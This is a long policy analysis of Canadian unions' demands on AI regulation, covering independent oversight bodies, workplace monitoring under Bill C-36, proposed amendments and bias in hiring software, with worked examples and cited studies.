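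Another possible cause of distrust is unfamiliarity. Only 24% of Canadians have had any training in AI, and Canada ranks even lower on AI training and literacy than on trust. If people distrust AI because they don't know it, free courses might raise trust more than a statute would. The government cites an OECD survey of factory and finance workers in which 80% of those using AI thought it improved their performance. That finding fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that people who dislike AI avoid using it and so aren't counted among its users.

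The third premise is the weakest, at least for businesses. The strategy cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of firms without AI don't see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. The government calls this "a translation problem" and proposes practical help, which seems sensible. But elsewhere it says that low literacy and low trust are the "binding constraints" on adoption. If most firms without AI don't see a use for it, trust is probably not what is stopping them.

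Individuals also use AI while distrusting it. The strategy ranks Canada 15th in the world for personal use, at 37%, well above its ranking on trust. The two rankings may cover different sets of countries, so the gap is only suggestive. More importantly for unions, the people who distrust AI at work often aren't the ones who decide to buy it. A warehouse worker's doubts won't stop the employer from installing a monitoring system, but they may affect how well it works, because people find ways around software they think is unfair. This is the most convincing version of the premise, but it concerns how well businesses use AI, and the government's target only counts how many use it.

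Even if all three premises were true, the government's timetable would not follow from them. The government is already funding AI adoption, while its proposed regulator is unlikely to be working before 2028. If trust had to come before adoption, this would be the wrong order. Ministers seem to believe trust and adoption can grow together, and the evidence above does not rule that out.

The Canadian Labour Congress (CLC) does not need most of this argument. Its 2023 brief said that companies in a competitive race could not be relied on to protect the public interest voluntarily, and that the government should not both regulate and promote the industry. Neither point depends on whether regulation speeds up adoption. The CLC's reasons for regulating would still hold if regulation slowed adoption slightly, although the government would lose its main reason.

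The Government of Canada has since accepted part of the CLC's reasoning in its approach to online harms. Its *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* states that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with these harms. The government has not explained why voluntary action by employers should work better.

### The cost to small firms

Employers' most practical objection is that regulation burdens small firms most. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an impact assessment cost $20,000, for example, it would take 2% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $1 million, but 0.002% if it were $1 billion. Small and medium-sized businesses make up 99% of Canadian firms and employ 14.3 million people, according to the strategy, but only about 8% of them have adopted AI. Many already struggle with the cost and lack the expertise, and a new legal duty could persuade some of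 them not to adopt it.

According to DLA Piper, many in the technology sector thought AIDA might turn out stricter than the European Union's AI Act, and that this was too great a risk for a middle-sized country trying to attract AI companies. On a panel with Solomon in September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the bar and then "pull up the ladder behind them". He asked for more participants in writing the rules but did not reject regulation, according to The Canadian Press.

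Others mainly object to haste. "Faster doesn't mean better," said the witness in the House of Commons testimony, who pointed out that copyright, liability, trademark and data protection law already apply to AI. The witness said the government should look for gaps in those laws before writing another AIDA.

The objection about small firms is a good argument against badly designed rules but a much weaker one against rules in general. A law can put most of the work on the developer, who tests a hiring program once for thousands of customers. It can also exempt low-risk uses, such as a bakery writing advertisements with a chatbot. AIDA would have put its main duties on high-impact systems, which would probably have spared most small businesses. The CLC wants to regulate systems outside that category too, which makes this defence harder for it to use unless it would accept much lighter duties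 for those systems.

Having no general law also has disadvantages. DLA Piper warns companies to expect overlapping obligations from several statutes, and a small firm without a lawyer may find three partial laws harder to follow than one complete law. Anyone following the advice to look for gaps first can easily find one in employment. Quebec's data protection law lets people put their case to a staff member who can review a decision, but only if software made the decision on its own, so it doesn't cover a worker whose manager approved the software's recommendation. None of the four areas of law that the witness listed requires an employer to consult workers before introducing an AI system.

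The strategy's international figures are also weak evidence against the idea that strict regulation prevents adoption. It puts AI adoption among small and medium-sized firms at 26% in Germany, 18% in France and between 29% and 42% in the leading Nordic countries, all well above Canada's 8%. Firms in these countries reached these rates under Europe's privacy regulation, which has applied since 2018 and is stricter than Canada's privacy law. However, adoption could be higher there for unrelated reasons, and might be higher still with looser rules.

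### The European Union's AI Act

Unlike Canada, the EU has a general AI statute. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, lists employment as a high-risk area in the law itself instead of leaving the question to later regulations. The high-risk uses include software for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, assigning tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring performance. Developers of these systems must manage risks and document how the systems work. Employers must arrange human oversight and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

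Most of the employment rules have been slower to arrive. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing them for employment systems until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. On that schedule, European employers would face rules specifically about work only about half a year before Canada's proposed regulator, which would focus on privacy and online safety instead, could be running.

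In 2023, the CLC called AIDA "notably inferior" to the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft. The technology sector, however, feared that AIDA would be stricter. Both views were reasonable because so much of the Canadian bill depended on regulations that nobody had written yet.

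## Independent oversight

The CLC called for independent oversight of AI on 4 June, and again six days later in its release about the Geneva speech. The Northern Territories Federation of Labour (NTFL) reposted that release as *Canada's unions take concerns over AI and labour rights to global stage*. The CLC did not name an overseer or explain what powers one should have in either statement. The best indication of what it wants is its 2023 objection to the commissioner proposed in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which never became law. The CLC may want something different now, since that objection is three years old and concerned a different proposal.

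### What the CLC wanted in 2023

AIDA would have let the industry minister designate a senior official of the industry department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to help enforce the Act. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) explains that the minister would have held the strongest powers. For example, the minister could have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

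The industry department would also have drafted most of the detailed rules, and until then its main job in AI had been to promote research and help companies sell the technology. The Canadian Labour Congress called it "inappropriate" to put the commissioner there, because the office would have "confused, divergent and conflicting objectives". It wanted the position to be independent, but did not say who should appoint the commissioner or how long the term should be. The Canadian Association of Professional Employees supported the idea a few months later and added that the selection process should be independent.

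The CLC argued for an independent commissioner under a separate heading in its brief but did not include the idea in the five recommendations at the end. Those recommendations did include a permanent advisory council, which the CLC wanted to advise on research, regulation and the enforcement of AIDA. Chris Roberts told MPs that month that giving workers a voice in oversight "starts with" such a council, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

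But a council like this would not provide independent oversight, because its members would represent particular groups and the minister could ignore their advice. A commissioner should be independent of such groups and hard to ignore. The government has since given unions a version of the council, the AI and Labour Advisory Council, but has not offered them the commissioner.

### How to test for independence

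"Independent" is an easy word to put in a press release. Gowling WLG, for instance, describes the regulator planned in Bill C-36, the privacy bill, as independent, while the law professor Michael Geist thinks the bill would badly weaken independence. Four questions make the disagreement easier to settle:

1. Who appoints the head of the body, and who can remove them?
2. Who sets its budget?
3. Can it inspect workplaces or software, give orders and impose fines?
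4. Can a worker complain to it?

The first two are about independence. The other two are about whether the body oversees anything.

A regulator's independence depends partly on how easily the government can remove its head. In January 2008 the federal cabinet removed Linda Keen as president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission after the commission refused to let a reactor at Chalk River restart without safety upgrades. The reactor made medical isotopes, which were running short, so the government had a serious reason to want it restarted. But the state-owned company that ran the reactor answered to the same minister as the commission. A court later upheld the removal because Keen held the presidency only for as long as cabinet wished.

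The Canadian candidates differ less in how they are funded. Parliament votes the money for all of them, but only the government can request it. MPs can examine the requests, as they did in May 2026 for the lobbying and ethics commissioners, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026). But a government that dislikes a watchdog can still freeze the watchdog's budget while its caseload grows.

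Many useful activities don't include the power to make an organization stop what it is doing. Suppose a bank uses software to score its staff. An advisory council can warn the minister that the scores are unreliable, and researchers can measure how unreliable they are. A certifier can refuse to put its label on the product, and the bank's internal auditors can check whether managers follow the bank's policy, but none of them can make the bank stop using the software.

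### The candidates

| Body | Who picks and removes the head | Powers | Can a worker complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA's commissioner (never created) | The industry minister | Would have helped the minister, who could demand records, order a system off and impose penalties | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | The industry department runs it | Research and testing only | No |
| Canada Trusted AI Certification (planned) | Not announced | Presumably granting or refusing a label | Not announced |
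| Privacy Commissioner | Cabinet appoints with the approval of both houses of Parliament; removal also needs both houses | Can investigate, recommend and go to court, but not order or fine companies | Yes, about personal information |
| Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission (planned in Bills C-34 and C-36) | Cabinet | Can inspect, order and fine | Yes, about personal information |
| Canadian Human Rights Commission | Cabinet appoints; removal needs both houses | Can investigate and send cases to a tribunal, which can give orders | Yes, about discrimination |
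| Federal labour inspectors | They are civil servants under the labour minister | Can inspect, order and fine | Yes, about labour standards and safety |

No body in the table has both strong independence and strong powers of its own. The Human Rights Commission and the tribunal together come closest, but they deal only with discrimination.

#### The institute and the certification program

In AI for All, the Government of Canada promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which would track new risks, do technical research and run "transparent evaluations" of AI models. These evaluations could help workers. If the institute published a test showing that a widely used model gives lower scores to people with certain accents, a dismissed worker could use that as evidence. But the institute's job is to evaluate models, and most problems at work depend on how an employer uses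 them, since a model that passes every test can still be a terrible basis for firing someone.

The certification program has the same weakness. The government wants it to help people "identify trustworthy AI products in the marketplace", so the label would be for buyers, in this case employers. The strategy doesn't specify who would run the program, whether it would be voluntary, or how a product could lose its label. The government also promises to renew funding for the AI program of the Standards Council of Canada, which supports standards for testing and certifying AI. Good standards would give a future inspector something to measure against, but no such inspector exists yet.

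The measures do not meet the CLC's demand for independent oversight. That does not make them bad, and the strategy does not present them as a regulator.

#### The Privacy Commissioner and the body that would replace it

The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has the most independence. As an Agent of Parliament, he reports directly to the House of Commons and the Senate, not to a minister. His powers over companies are weak, and he has complained about this, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"*. He investigates and makes recommendations, and if a company refuses to comply, the dispute can go to the Federal Court.

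Bill C-36 would make the regulator of privacy in business more powerful but less independent. It would move oversight to a new commission of five members chosen by cabinet. The commission could audit companies, give binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne would oversee only the federal government's handling of personal information.

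Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, calls this "a serious downgrade in independence". As far as he can tell, no comparable democracy has the same body oversee business privacy and police online harms. Britain and Australia each have two regulators that coordinate, and EU law requires every member country to have an independent data protection authority. The campaign group OpenMedia objects that the new commission would report to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, who is also supposed to attract foreign AI investors. The CLC made a very similar objection about AIDA's commissioner.

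There is a decent case for the new regulator. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault concedes in *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* (2026) that the person in charge of privacy would have no fixed term, would report through the minister and would have to follow the minister's directions on some matters. But it argues that a watchdog most needs independence from government when it investigates government, which Dufresne would continue to do. Of the nine Agents of Parliament, he is the only one who directly oversees private companies. A single regulator could also give companies consistent answers when a problem involves privacy, online safety and AI.

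That argument works better for a bank than for an AI company. The government plans to buy stakes in Canadian AI companies and to become, in DLA Piper's words, their "strategic anchor customer". If one of those companies sold a biased hiring program, the regulator would be investigating a business that the government partly owned and bought from. The bill would also require the regulator, whenever it used its powers, to weigh economic growth, competition and innovation alongside the purpose of the law and the sensitivity of the data. The CLC's old worry about conflicting objectives would then apply to the regulator's own legal duties, wherever it was housed.

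In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Dufresne welcomed the stronger enforcement powers, noted that his office would lose its private-sector duties, and said he would send Parliament his recommendations later.

#### Human rights and labour

The Canadian Human Rights Commission handles discrimination complaints against federal departments and federally regulated employers. Its members are well protected from cabinet, since removing one requires a request from both houses of Parliament. The Commission can't order an employer to do anything, but it can send a complaint to the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, which can order compensation, reinstatement or a change in the employer's practices. The Commission can also start its own complaints, which would help when software slightly disadvantages thousands of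 people and none of them notices.

Federal labour inspectors, by contrast, can enter a workplace, examine records, order an employer to comply and start the process that leads to a fine. They are civil servants who work for the labour minister, so they aren't independent of government. But the labour minister isn't in charge of promoting the AI industry, and that is the separation that matters for the CLC's 2023 complaint. The inspectors' main problem is that the Canada Labour Code gives them almost nothing to enforce on AI. They can act if an automated work pace injures people or a payroll program underpays them, but no provision in the Code requires the software that ranks employees to be accurate.

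### A bank employee dismissed over a score

Suppose a bank dismisses a non-unionized call-centre employee after three years because software ranked her in the bottom tenth of her team. A manager approved the decision.

Her best option is the unjust dismissal procedure in Part III of the Code, which is open to most non-managers who have worked for their employer for a year and aren't covered by a collective agreement. She can ask the bank for written reasons, which it must give within 15 days, and she has 90 days to complain. The Labour Program first tries to settle the case. If that fails, the Canada Industrial Relations Board, a labour tribunal, can order the bank to pay her or take her back.

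For a bank employee dismissed over a software-generated score, a complaint to the Board is a better remedy than the debate about AI law might suggest. The bank has to show just cause, so it would have to defend the score, which may be hard if nobody there can explain how the software produced it. But the Board decides only whether the dismissal was just, and it can't order the bank to stop scoring other employees. It also can't hear the complaint if the bank can show that it let the employee go because it no longer needed the position.

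She could also go to the Privacy Commissioner, because federal privacy law covers bank employees' personal information, as Charland and colleagues point out. She could ask the bank for the data it holds on her, and complain if the bank refused or had collected more than it reasonably needed. The commissioner could recommend changes but couldn't get her job back. An investigation might also take a while. His office opened one into OpenAI in 2023 and published its findings in 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault, although that was a far bigger case than hers. Bill C-36 would add a right to an explanation of the score.

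The Human Rights Commission could act only if she had grounds to think the score was discriminatory, for example because the software misheard her accent or counted breaks she took because of a disability. To show a pattern, she would want the bank's records of her colleagues' scores, which she doesn't have. The Commission's investigators could ask for them, but only after she had made a strong enough case for the Commission to take up.

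If a worker lost her job at a bank, a labour inspector could check that she got her final pay and severance. The AI Safety Institute has no process for handling complaints. The commissioner under the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would not have had one either, although the minister could have demanded the bank's records on its AI software and, in an extreme case, ordered the bank to stop using it.

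So she isn't helpless, but she may have to bring three complaints to three bodies, each of which looks at one part of the problem. The larger gaps are elsewhere:

- She may never find out that a score existed. If the bank's written reasons just say "poor performance", she might not think to ask.
- No federal body has a duty to check the software before the bank uses it on staff.
- If the software is neither biased nor intrusive but simply bad at measuring work, the dismissal procedure is her only strong remedy. Privacy law does require personal information to be accurate, but the commissioner can't enforce this with an order.
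- A job applicant whom the same software rejected can't use the dismissal procedure at all.

A nurse whom a Halifax hospital dismissed in the same way would have to rely on Nova Scotia's laws and her union.

### Should the promoter also be the regulator?

In 2023, the CLC argued that a minister responsible for getting far more businesses to use AI has a reason to avoid decisions that would slow those businesses down. A regulator sometimes has to make such decisions, for example by ordering a popular product off the market. The government also has a large financial stake in AI. It has invested over $4.4 billion in AI since 2016, according to the Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work.

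A minister responsible for AI adoption could put off an order to switch off a system, even while sincerely believing that people adopt AI only if they trust it. The order would immediately hurt a company that will complain loudly, while any gain in trust would come slowly and be hard to trace to the decision. Ministers could answer that promoting AI doesn't conflict with regulating it, because a tough regulator builds the trust that adoption needs, and that may be right in the long run.

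It is much less certain how much damage the conflict does in practice. Canada has never had an AI regulator, so it has no record of one going easy on the industry. Canada tolerates some overlap in other fields. For example, the transport minister is responsible for both the airline industry and aviation safety, and flying in Canada is very safe. But even there, a separate Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. This suggests that the minimum may be an independent body that can investigate and publish its findings, while another part of government holds the power to give orders. The CLC asked for more than that in 2023.

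One practical objection to a new independent regulator is that it would struggle to hire experts, because few people understand AI systems well and AI companies can pay them far more than a small public office can. But a regulator inside the industry department would have the same problem, and an independent one could borrow the AI Safety Institute's tests. Much of the relevant knowledge also isn't technical. For example, knowing about call centres helps more than knowing about neural networks when judging whether a call-centre score is a fair basis for dismissal.

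A better objection is that a new regulator would take a long time to set up. Geist estimates that the reformed privacy law won't take effect in practice until 2030 or later because C-36 relies on a new regulator. Parliament hadn't yet debated an AI regulator, so one would take even longer. The objection that a regulator would cost too much is weaker, since the government's growth fund for AI companies is worth ten times what it promised the AI Safety Institute.

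The third objection is overlap, and AIDA is a good example. The bill defined "biased output" by the grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act, according to the text published by the law firm DWW (2023). Two bodies could therefore have examined the same hiring program for the same bias and reached different conclusions. Regulators can reduce this problem by agreeing on who does what, as Australia's privacy and online safety regulators did in April 2026. Delegates at the CLC's convention asked for cooperation among existing regulators, which suggests they weren't set on a single new regulator.

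For workers under federal labour law, the objections about cost and overlap are reasons to strengthen existing bodies. Parliament could let the Privacy Commissioner give orders and impose fines, and could amend the Canada Labour Code to require employers to test software before using it to discipline or dismiss people. Labour inspectors would enforce that requirement. This would be quicker than building a new agency and would keep both kinds of enforcement away from the AI minister. It would not help workers under provincial labour law, such as the nurse in Halifax, and software developers would still have no dedicated regulator. The CLC hasn't said whether it would accept this. PIPSC probably wouldn't, because it wants an independent AI regulator that would oversee the government itself, and labour inspectors are part of that government.

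## Protection from surveillance and discrimination at work

The CLC's June statement put surveillance and discrimination into one demand, but they are different harms. Surveillance concerns what an employer collects about workers, such as where they go, what they type and how they sound, while discrimination concerns how the employer's decisions treat them. A camera in a locker room is surveillance even if nobody acts on the footage, and a hiring program that marks down foreign degrees can discriminate using only the résumé an applicant chose to send.

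Surveillance and discrimination combine when an automated system uses monitoring data to make decisions about workers. Suppose a call centre requires agents to say ten set phrases on every call, and its software flags anyone who averages fewer than nine. Two agents always say all ten. The software recognizes 97% of one agent's phrases but only 85% of the other's, because it handles her accent badly. It records her average as 8.5 phrases a call and flags her. After the third flag, a manager disciplines her.

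Under privacy law, the issue would be whether the employer should have been transcribing every call, and under human rights law, whether the score treated her worse because of her ethnic origin. She could lose on the privacy issue and still win on the human rights issue, since an employer can have a good reason to record calls but score them unfairly.

### Monitoring in Canadian workplaces

Unions representing call-centre staff say call centres use software of this kind. On 30 April 2026, an alliance of telecommunications unions, including Unifor, the United Steelworkers and CUPE, testified to the House of Commons industry committee. The alliance represents 32,000 workers at companies such as Bell, Rogers and Telus. Roch Leblanc of Unifor told MPs that employers were using AI to track technicians' movements and time their tasks. Narcity's *Telecom union wants restrictions over use of AI*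 reports that AI could also analyze call-centre conversations word by word to reroute calls or find patterns linked to sales. Leblanc said this monitoring increased stress and workloads, and asked governments to restrict it.

Leblanc also said that at least one company was using AI to mask the accents of agents overseas. The alliance complained that customers might think they were talking to someone in Canada and not realize that the job had moved abroad. This concerns offshoring and honesty more than surveillance, and Canadian privacy law for employees would do little for an agent in another country. Leblanc's proposal that companies tell customers when they use AI fits the problem better. The software should also worry Canadian workers with the same accents, because a company that pays to mask an accent presumably thinks customers dislike it and might avoid hiring people who have it.

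The testimony came from unions that want restrictions, and Narcity does not report a reply from the companies. A case from British Columbia shows in more detail how monitoring works, because a tribunal heard both sides. Karlee Besse, an accountant who worked from home, claimed that her firm, Reach CPA, had dismissed her without cause. The firm had put time-tracking software on her laptop and said it showed that her timesheets included about 50 hours she had not worked. Besse answered that she had worked from paper copies, which the software did not track. But the software did log printing, and the tribunal found that she had not printed nearly enough to support this. In January 2023, the tribunal ordered her to pay the firm back.

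The employer had a fair complaint in that case, and the software helped prove it. Besse got to see and dispute the data, but only because she brought a claim, and most monitoring never reaches a tribunal.

Nobody seems to have a good count of how many Canadian employers do this. A 2025 OECD survey asked over 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Canada wasn't in the survey, but Canadian firms often buy the same software as American ones, so their figure is probably closer to the American one than to Japan's. However, the OECD's category is broad enough to include a simple electronic timesheet. CUPE pointed out in its March brief that Statistics Canada does not collect data on AI use in the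 public sector.

### Which workers federal privacy law covers

The federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), covers customers' data in most of the country but employees' data only at federally regulated businesses. A shop in Toronto must follow it when recording what a customer buys, but not when recording how fast the cashier scans, because the province regulates employment there.

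| Who the worker is | Privacy law that applies to the job |
|---|---|
| Employee of a bank, airline, railway or telecom company, or an applicant to one | PIPEDA, which Bill C-36 would replace |
| Federal public servant | The Privacy Act, a separate federal statute |
| Employee of a provincially regulated business in Quebec, Alberta or British Columbia | The province's own privacy statute |
| Employee of a provincially regulated business in one of the other seven provinces | No general privacy statute |
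| Nurse, teacher or city worker | Provincial public-sector privacy law, which varies |

The main gap is in the fourth row, which includes most private-sector workers in Ontario, the largest province. They have some protection, since unions can challenge surveillance before an arbitrator and courts sometimes award damages for serious intrusions. But a non-unionized warehouse worker in Ontario has no privacy commissioner to complain to about a tracking device, and no federal privacy bill is likely to change that.

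### What Bill C-36 would do for employees

Bill C-36 would create the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The Act would protect employees of federally regulated businesses and people who apply to work there, as well as consumers, according to the application clause in Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026).

Employees would gain no new consent rights. Under the current law, a federally regulated employer can collect and use an employee's personal information without consent if the information is necessary to "establish, manage or terminate" the employment relationship and the employer has told the employee how it may use the information. Proteus-Cyber's *Employment relationship* reproduces the section, which Parliament added in 2015. Lawyers interviewed for Canadian HR Reporter's *The most significant change to Canada's private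 sector privacy legislation* said the exception would carry over to the new Act almost word for word.

An older dispute at Telus shows why the exception matters. The company wanted to record employees' voices so that software could identify them when they phoned in to its internal network, and some employees refused. In 2007 the Federal Court of Appeal accepted that the purpose was reasonable but held that Telus needed consent. Today, an employer in the same position could argue that under the 2015 exception it needs only to give notice. The employees could reply that a voiceprint isn't "necessary" when a password would work.

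The exception is reasonable because consent means little if someone could lose their job for refusing it, and no employer could run a payroll if staff could withhold their bank details. But without a consent requirement, employees' protection depends on how strictly the regulator interprets "necessary". Mondaq's *OPC Takes Firm Stance on Privacy in the Workplace* notes that the Privacy Commissioner's guidance gives no examples of monitoring that would qualify, not even monitoring for data security.

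The bill is also inconsistent about when a company must assess privacy risks in advance. A company that collects data without consent on the ground of its "legitimate interests" would first have to carry out a privacy impact assessment, according to *Bill C-36* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken. An employer using the employment exception apparently would not, unless it sent the data outside Canada, which requires a separate assessment. So a bank that scores its staff's voices would have to assess the risk if the server were in Virginia, but might not if it were in Montreal. Many employers would have to do an assessment anyway because they use foreign payroll and staff-management software, but it would be better to base the requirement on how intrusive the monitoring is than on where the server is.

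Employees would gain something in three other places.

The first is the definition of personal information, which would expressly include information "inferred about the individual". A worker's productivity score, or a software prediction that she is about to quit, would clearly count as her personal information. She could ask to see it and dispute it if it was wrong.

The second is a list of factors for deciding whether an employer's purpose is appropriate. Fasken says the list is the same as the one in the old Bill C-27, which included whether the collection is effective, whether the loss of privacy is proportionate, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the purpose at a similar cost. The factors would apply even when the employer doesn't need consent. A call centre, for example, could be asked why it analyzes every call instead of a sample.

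The third and newest gain concerns automated decisions. The bill defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", as quoted in Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026). An employer would have to disclose that it uses such a system for predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on someone. It would also have to explain a particular decision on request. The employee or applicant could then make written representations to a person able to review the decision.

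The definition includes software that only assists, so an employer couldn't avoid these duties by having a manager click "approve". Max Jarvie, a privacy lawyer, told Canadian HR Reporter that the duties would cover promotions, discipline, material effects on a bonus, and whether a candidate advances in interviews.

It is less clear whether they would cover the software that assigns shifts. A year of bad shifts might be similar to a dismissal, though a single one hardly would be. The phrase comes from European law. In a 2023 case about Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted that automatically allocating rides could significantly affect drivers because their income depended on it. A Canadian regulator wouldn't have to follow that ruling, but a union would cite it.

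The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Proposed Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* argues that many of the bill's supposed benefits restate protections that Canadians have had for over 25 years. That is a fair criticism of the appropriate-purposes test, because the Federal Court has weighed necessity and proportionality in employee surveillance cases since at least 2004. It is less fair to the right to make representations, which was not in Bill C-27. But that right is procedural, so the reviewer could read the employee's letter and change nothing. The bill also would not ban any kind of workplace monitoring outright or require employers to test their software for bias.

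None of this is close to taking effect. Bill C-36 was still waiting for the fall session on 19 September, according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026). Bill C-34, which would create the regulator, was with the House of Commons heritage committee by early November, and the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). Jarvie expected C-36 to pass fairly soon because the government has a majority, but employees would still have to wait for the new regulator.

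### CUPE's amendments and employers' reasons for monitoring

The slow timetable does leave unions time to seek amendments. The most specific public requests come from CUPE (2026), which published them on 7 October after the first meeting of the federal AI and Labour Advisory Council. It wants the new privacy law to:

- prohibit continuous surveillance of workers, and any monitoring on breaks, after hours or in sensitive areas such as washrooms;
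- ban high-risk technology at work, such as biometric, facial or emotion recognition;
- prohibit automated decision systems for significant employment decisions, such as discipline and dismissal.

In its March brief, CUPE also asked for a ban on repurposing data or selling it to third parties. The ban would be worth adding to the October list because it would let an employer keep security cameras but not use the footage to train software that rates staff.

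Security is one of the better reasons for employers to monitor workers. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell by 22% and sales rose by about 7%, apparently because servers put more effort into selling.

The case for monitoring as a general way to make people work harder is much weaker. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues combined 94 samples with over 23,000 workers. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and a small increase in stress, which supports what Leblanc told MPs. These results are averages over very different systems, so a well-designed one may still help, but an employer who claims a productivity gain should have to show it.

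#### Continuous surveillance

Safety is employers' strongest reason for monitoring workers, and CUPE's first request is too broad as worded, because federal rules already require continuous monitoring for safety in some jobs. Many trucks and buses that cross provincial borders must carry a device that logs the driver's hours, because tired drivers cause fatal crashes. Since 2022, many locomotives have also had to carry voice and video recorders in the cab. The Transportation Safety Board had pressed for these recorders after a passenger train derailed in Burlington, Ontario, in 2012 and killed three crew members.

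CUPE could reply that an amendment would exempt monitoring that another law requires. That exemption would cover monitoring in trucks and trains, but not bank cameras that run all day to deter robbers and incidentally film the tellers, or a panic alarm that tracks a technician working alone in a remote area.

For cameras, it makes more sense to restrict how employers use the recordings. In 2004 the Federal Court allowed Canadian Pacific Railway to keep cameras in a Toronto rail yard, partly because nobody looked at the footage unless there had been an incident. A rule limiting employers to that kind of viewing would protect workers from a supervisor who watches the screen all day, which is what most people mean by continuous surveillance.

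The part about breaks and washrooms is easier to defend. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) reports that California enacted a ban on bathroom surveillance this year. The wording of such a ban matters, because employers can monitor washroom use without a camera. A call-centre system that records how long agents are logged out can reveal as much, and an employer will say that it needs this to know how many people are on the phones. A ban on after-hours monitoring would also need an exception for security, since a bank's security team needs to know if someone logs in to an employee's account from another continent at 3 a.m.

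#### Biometrics and emotion recognition

CUPE's second request groups together technologies that do different things. Some biometric systems verify a person's identity. Workers in restricted areas of Canada's major airports carry an identity card linked to their fingerprints and irises, and a complete ban on workplace biometrics would end that practice. Airports might be able to run security without it, but Parliament should make that decision deliberately, not as a side effect of a privacy amendment.

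The case for banning emotion recognition, which guesses what someone feels from a face or voice, is much stronger. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to emotion, since people are often angry without scowling and often scowl for other reasons. Newer software may do better, but the problem lies partly in faces themselves. Canada could copy the European Union's ban, which would still allow a camera that detects a driver's eyes closing.

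Bill C-36 would do less than either. It lists biometric information that can identify someone as "sensitive", along with health information and union membership. The regulator would count this label against an employer when judging whether a purpose is appropriate, but the label doesn't prohibit anything. The list doesn't mention emotions, although it isn't exhaustive.

#### Automated discipline and dismissal

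The third request would cause trouble because the bill defines an automated decision system to include anything "rules-based" that assists a decision. A program that adds up late arrivals and alerts a manager at the tenth would qualify, so a complete ban would force managers to count by hand. That would probably help no one, since managers are more likely than the program to make mistakes or play favourites.

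California's rule is narrower. From 1 July 2027, employers there may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions. A human reviewer must independently verify the decision using information from outside the system. In the call-centre example, the manager would have to listen to some of the agent's calls and would soon hear her say all ten phrases.

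This seems better than both CUPE's ban and the government's bill. It allows the counting program but blocks the unexamined score. Under C-36, a human would review the decision only after it was made, and only if the employee knew to ask.

### How hiring software learns to discriminate

Unlike employees, job applicants usually can't talk to colleagues or a union. Researchers have studied discrimination by AI most closely in hiring.

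A hiring program can pick up bias from the past decisions it learns from. Suppose an employer's managers used to reject anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. The employer trains a model on those decisions, removing gender from the data to make the model fair. The model learns to reject people with such gaps and to select 20% of everyone else. Then 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, all equally good at the job. Of these applicants, 10% of the men and 40% of the women have a gap of more than a year, and most of the women with gaps took time off to raise children.

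| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected for a gap | 100 | 400 |
| Remaining | 900 | 600 |
| Selected (20% of those remaining) | 180 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 18% | 12% |

Women's selection rate is two-thirds of men's, although the model was not given anyone's gender. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, but Canada has no fixed threshold.

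Bias in AI models can differ from what one would expect. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and colleagues had several widely used models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' race and gender at random, so differences in scores had to come from the models. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

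That is a fairly small difference, and human recruiters may well be worse. In research published in 2011, the economist Philip Oreopoulos sent thousands of fictitious résumés to employers around Toronto. Applicants with English-sounding names got about 40% more calls than equally qualified applicants with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names (roughly 16% against 11%). The two studies measured different things in different countries, so their results aren't directly comparable. But an employer who replaces biased recruiters with a less biased model reduces discrimination, and a ban on hiring software could increase it.

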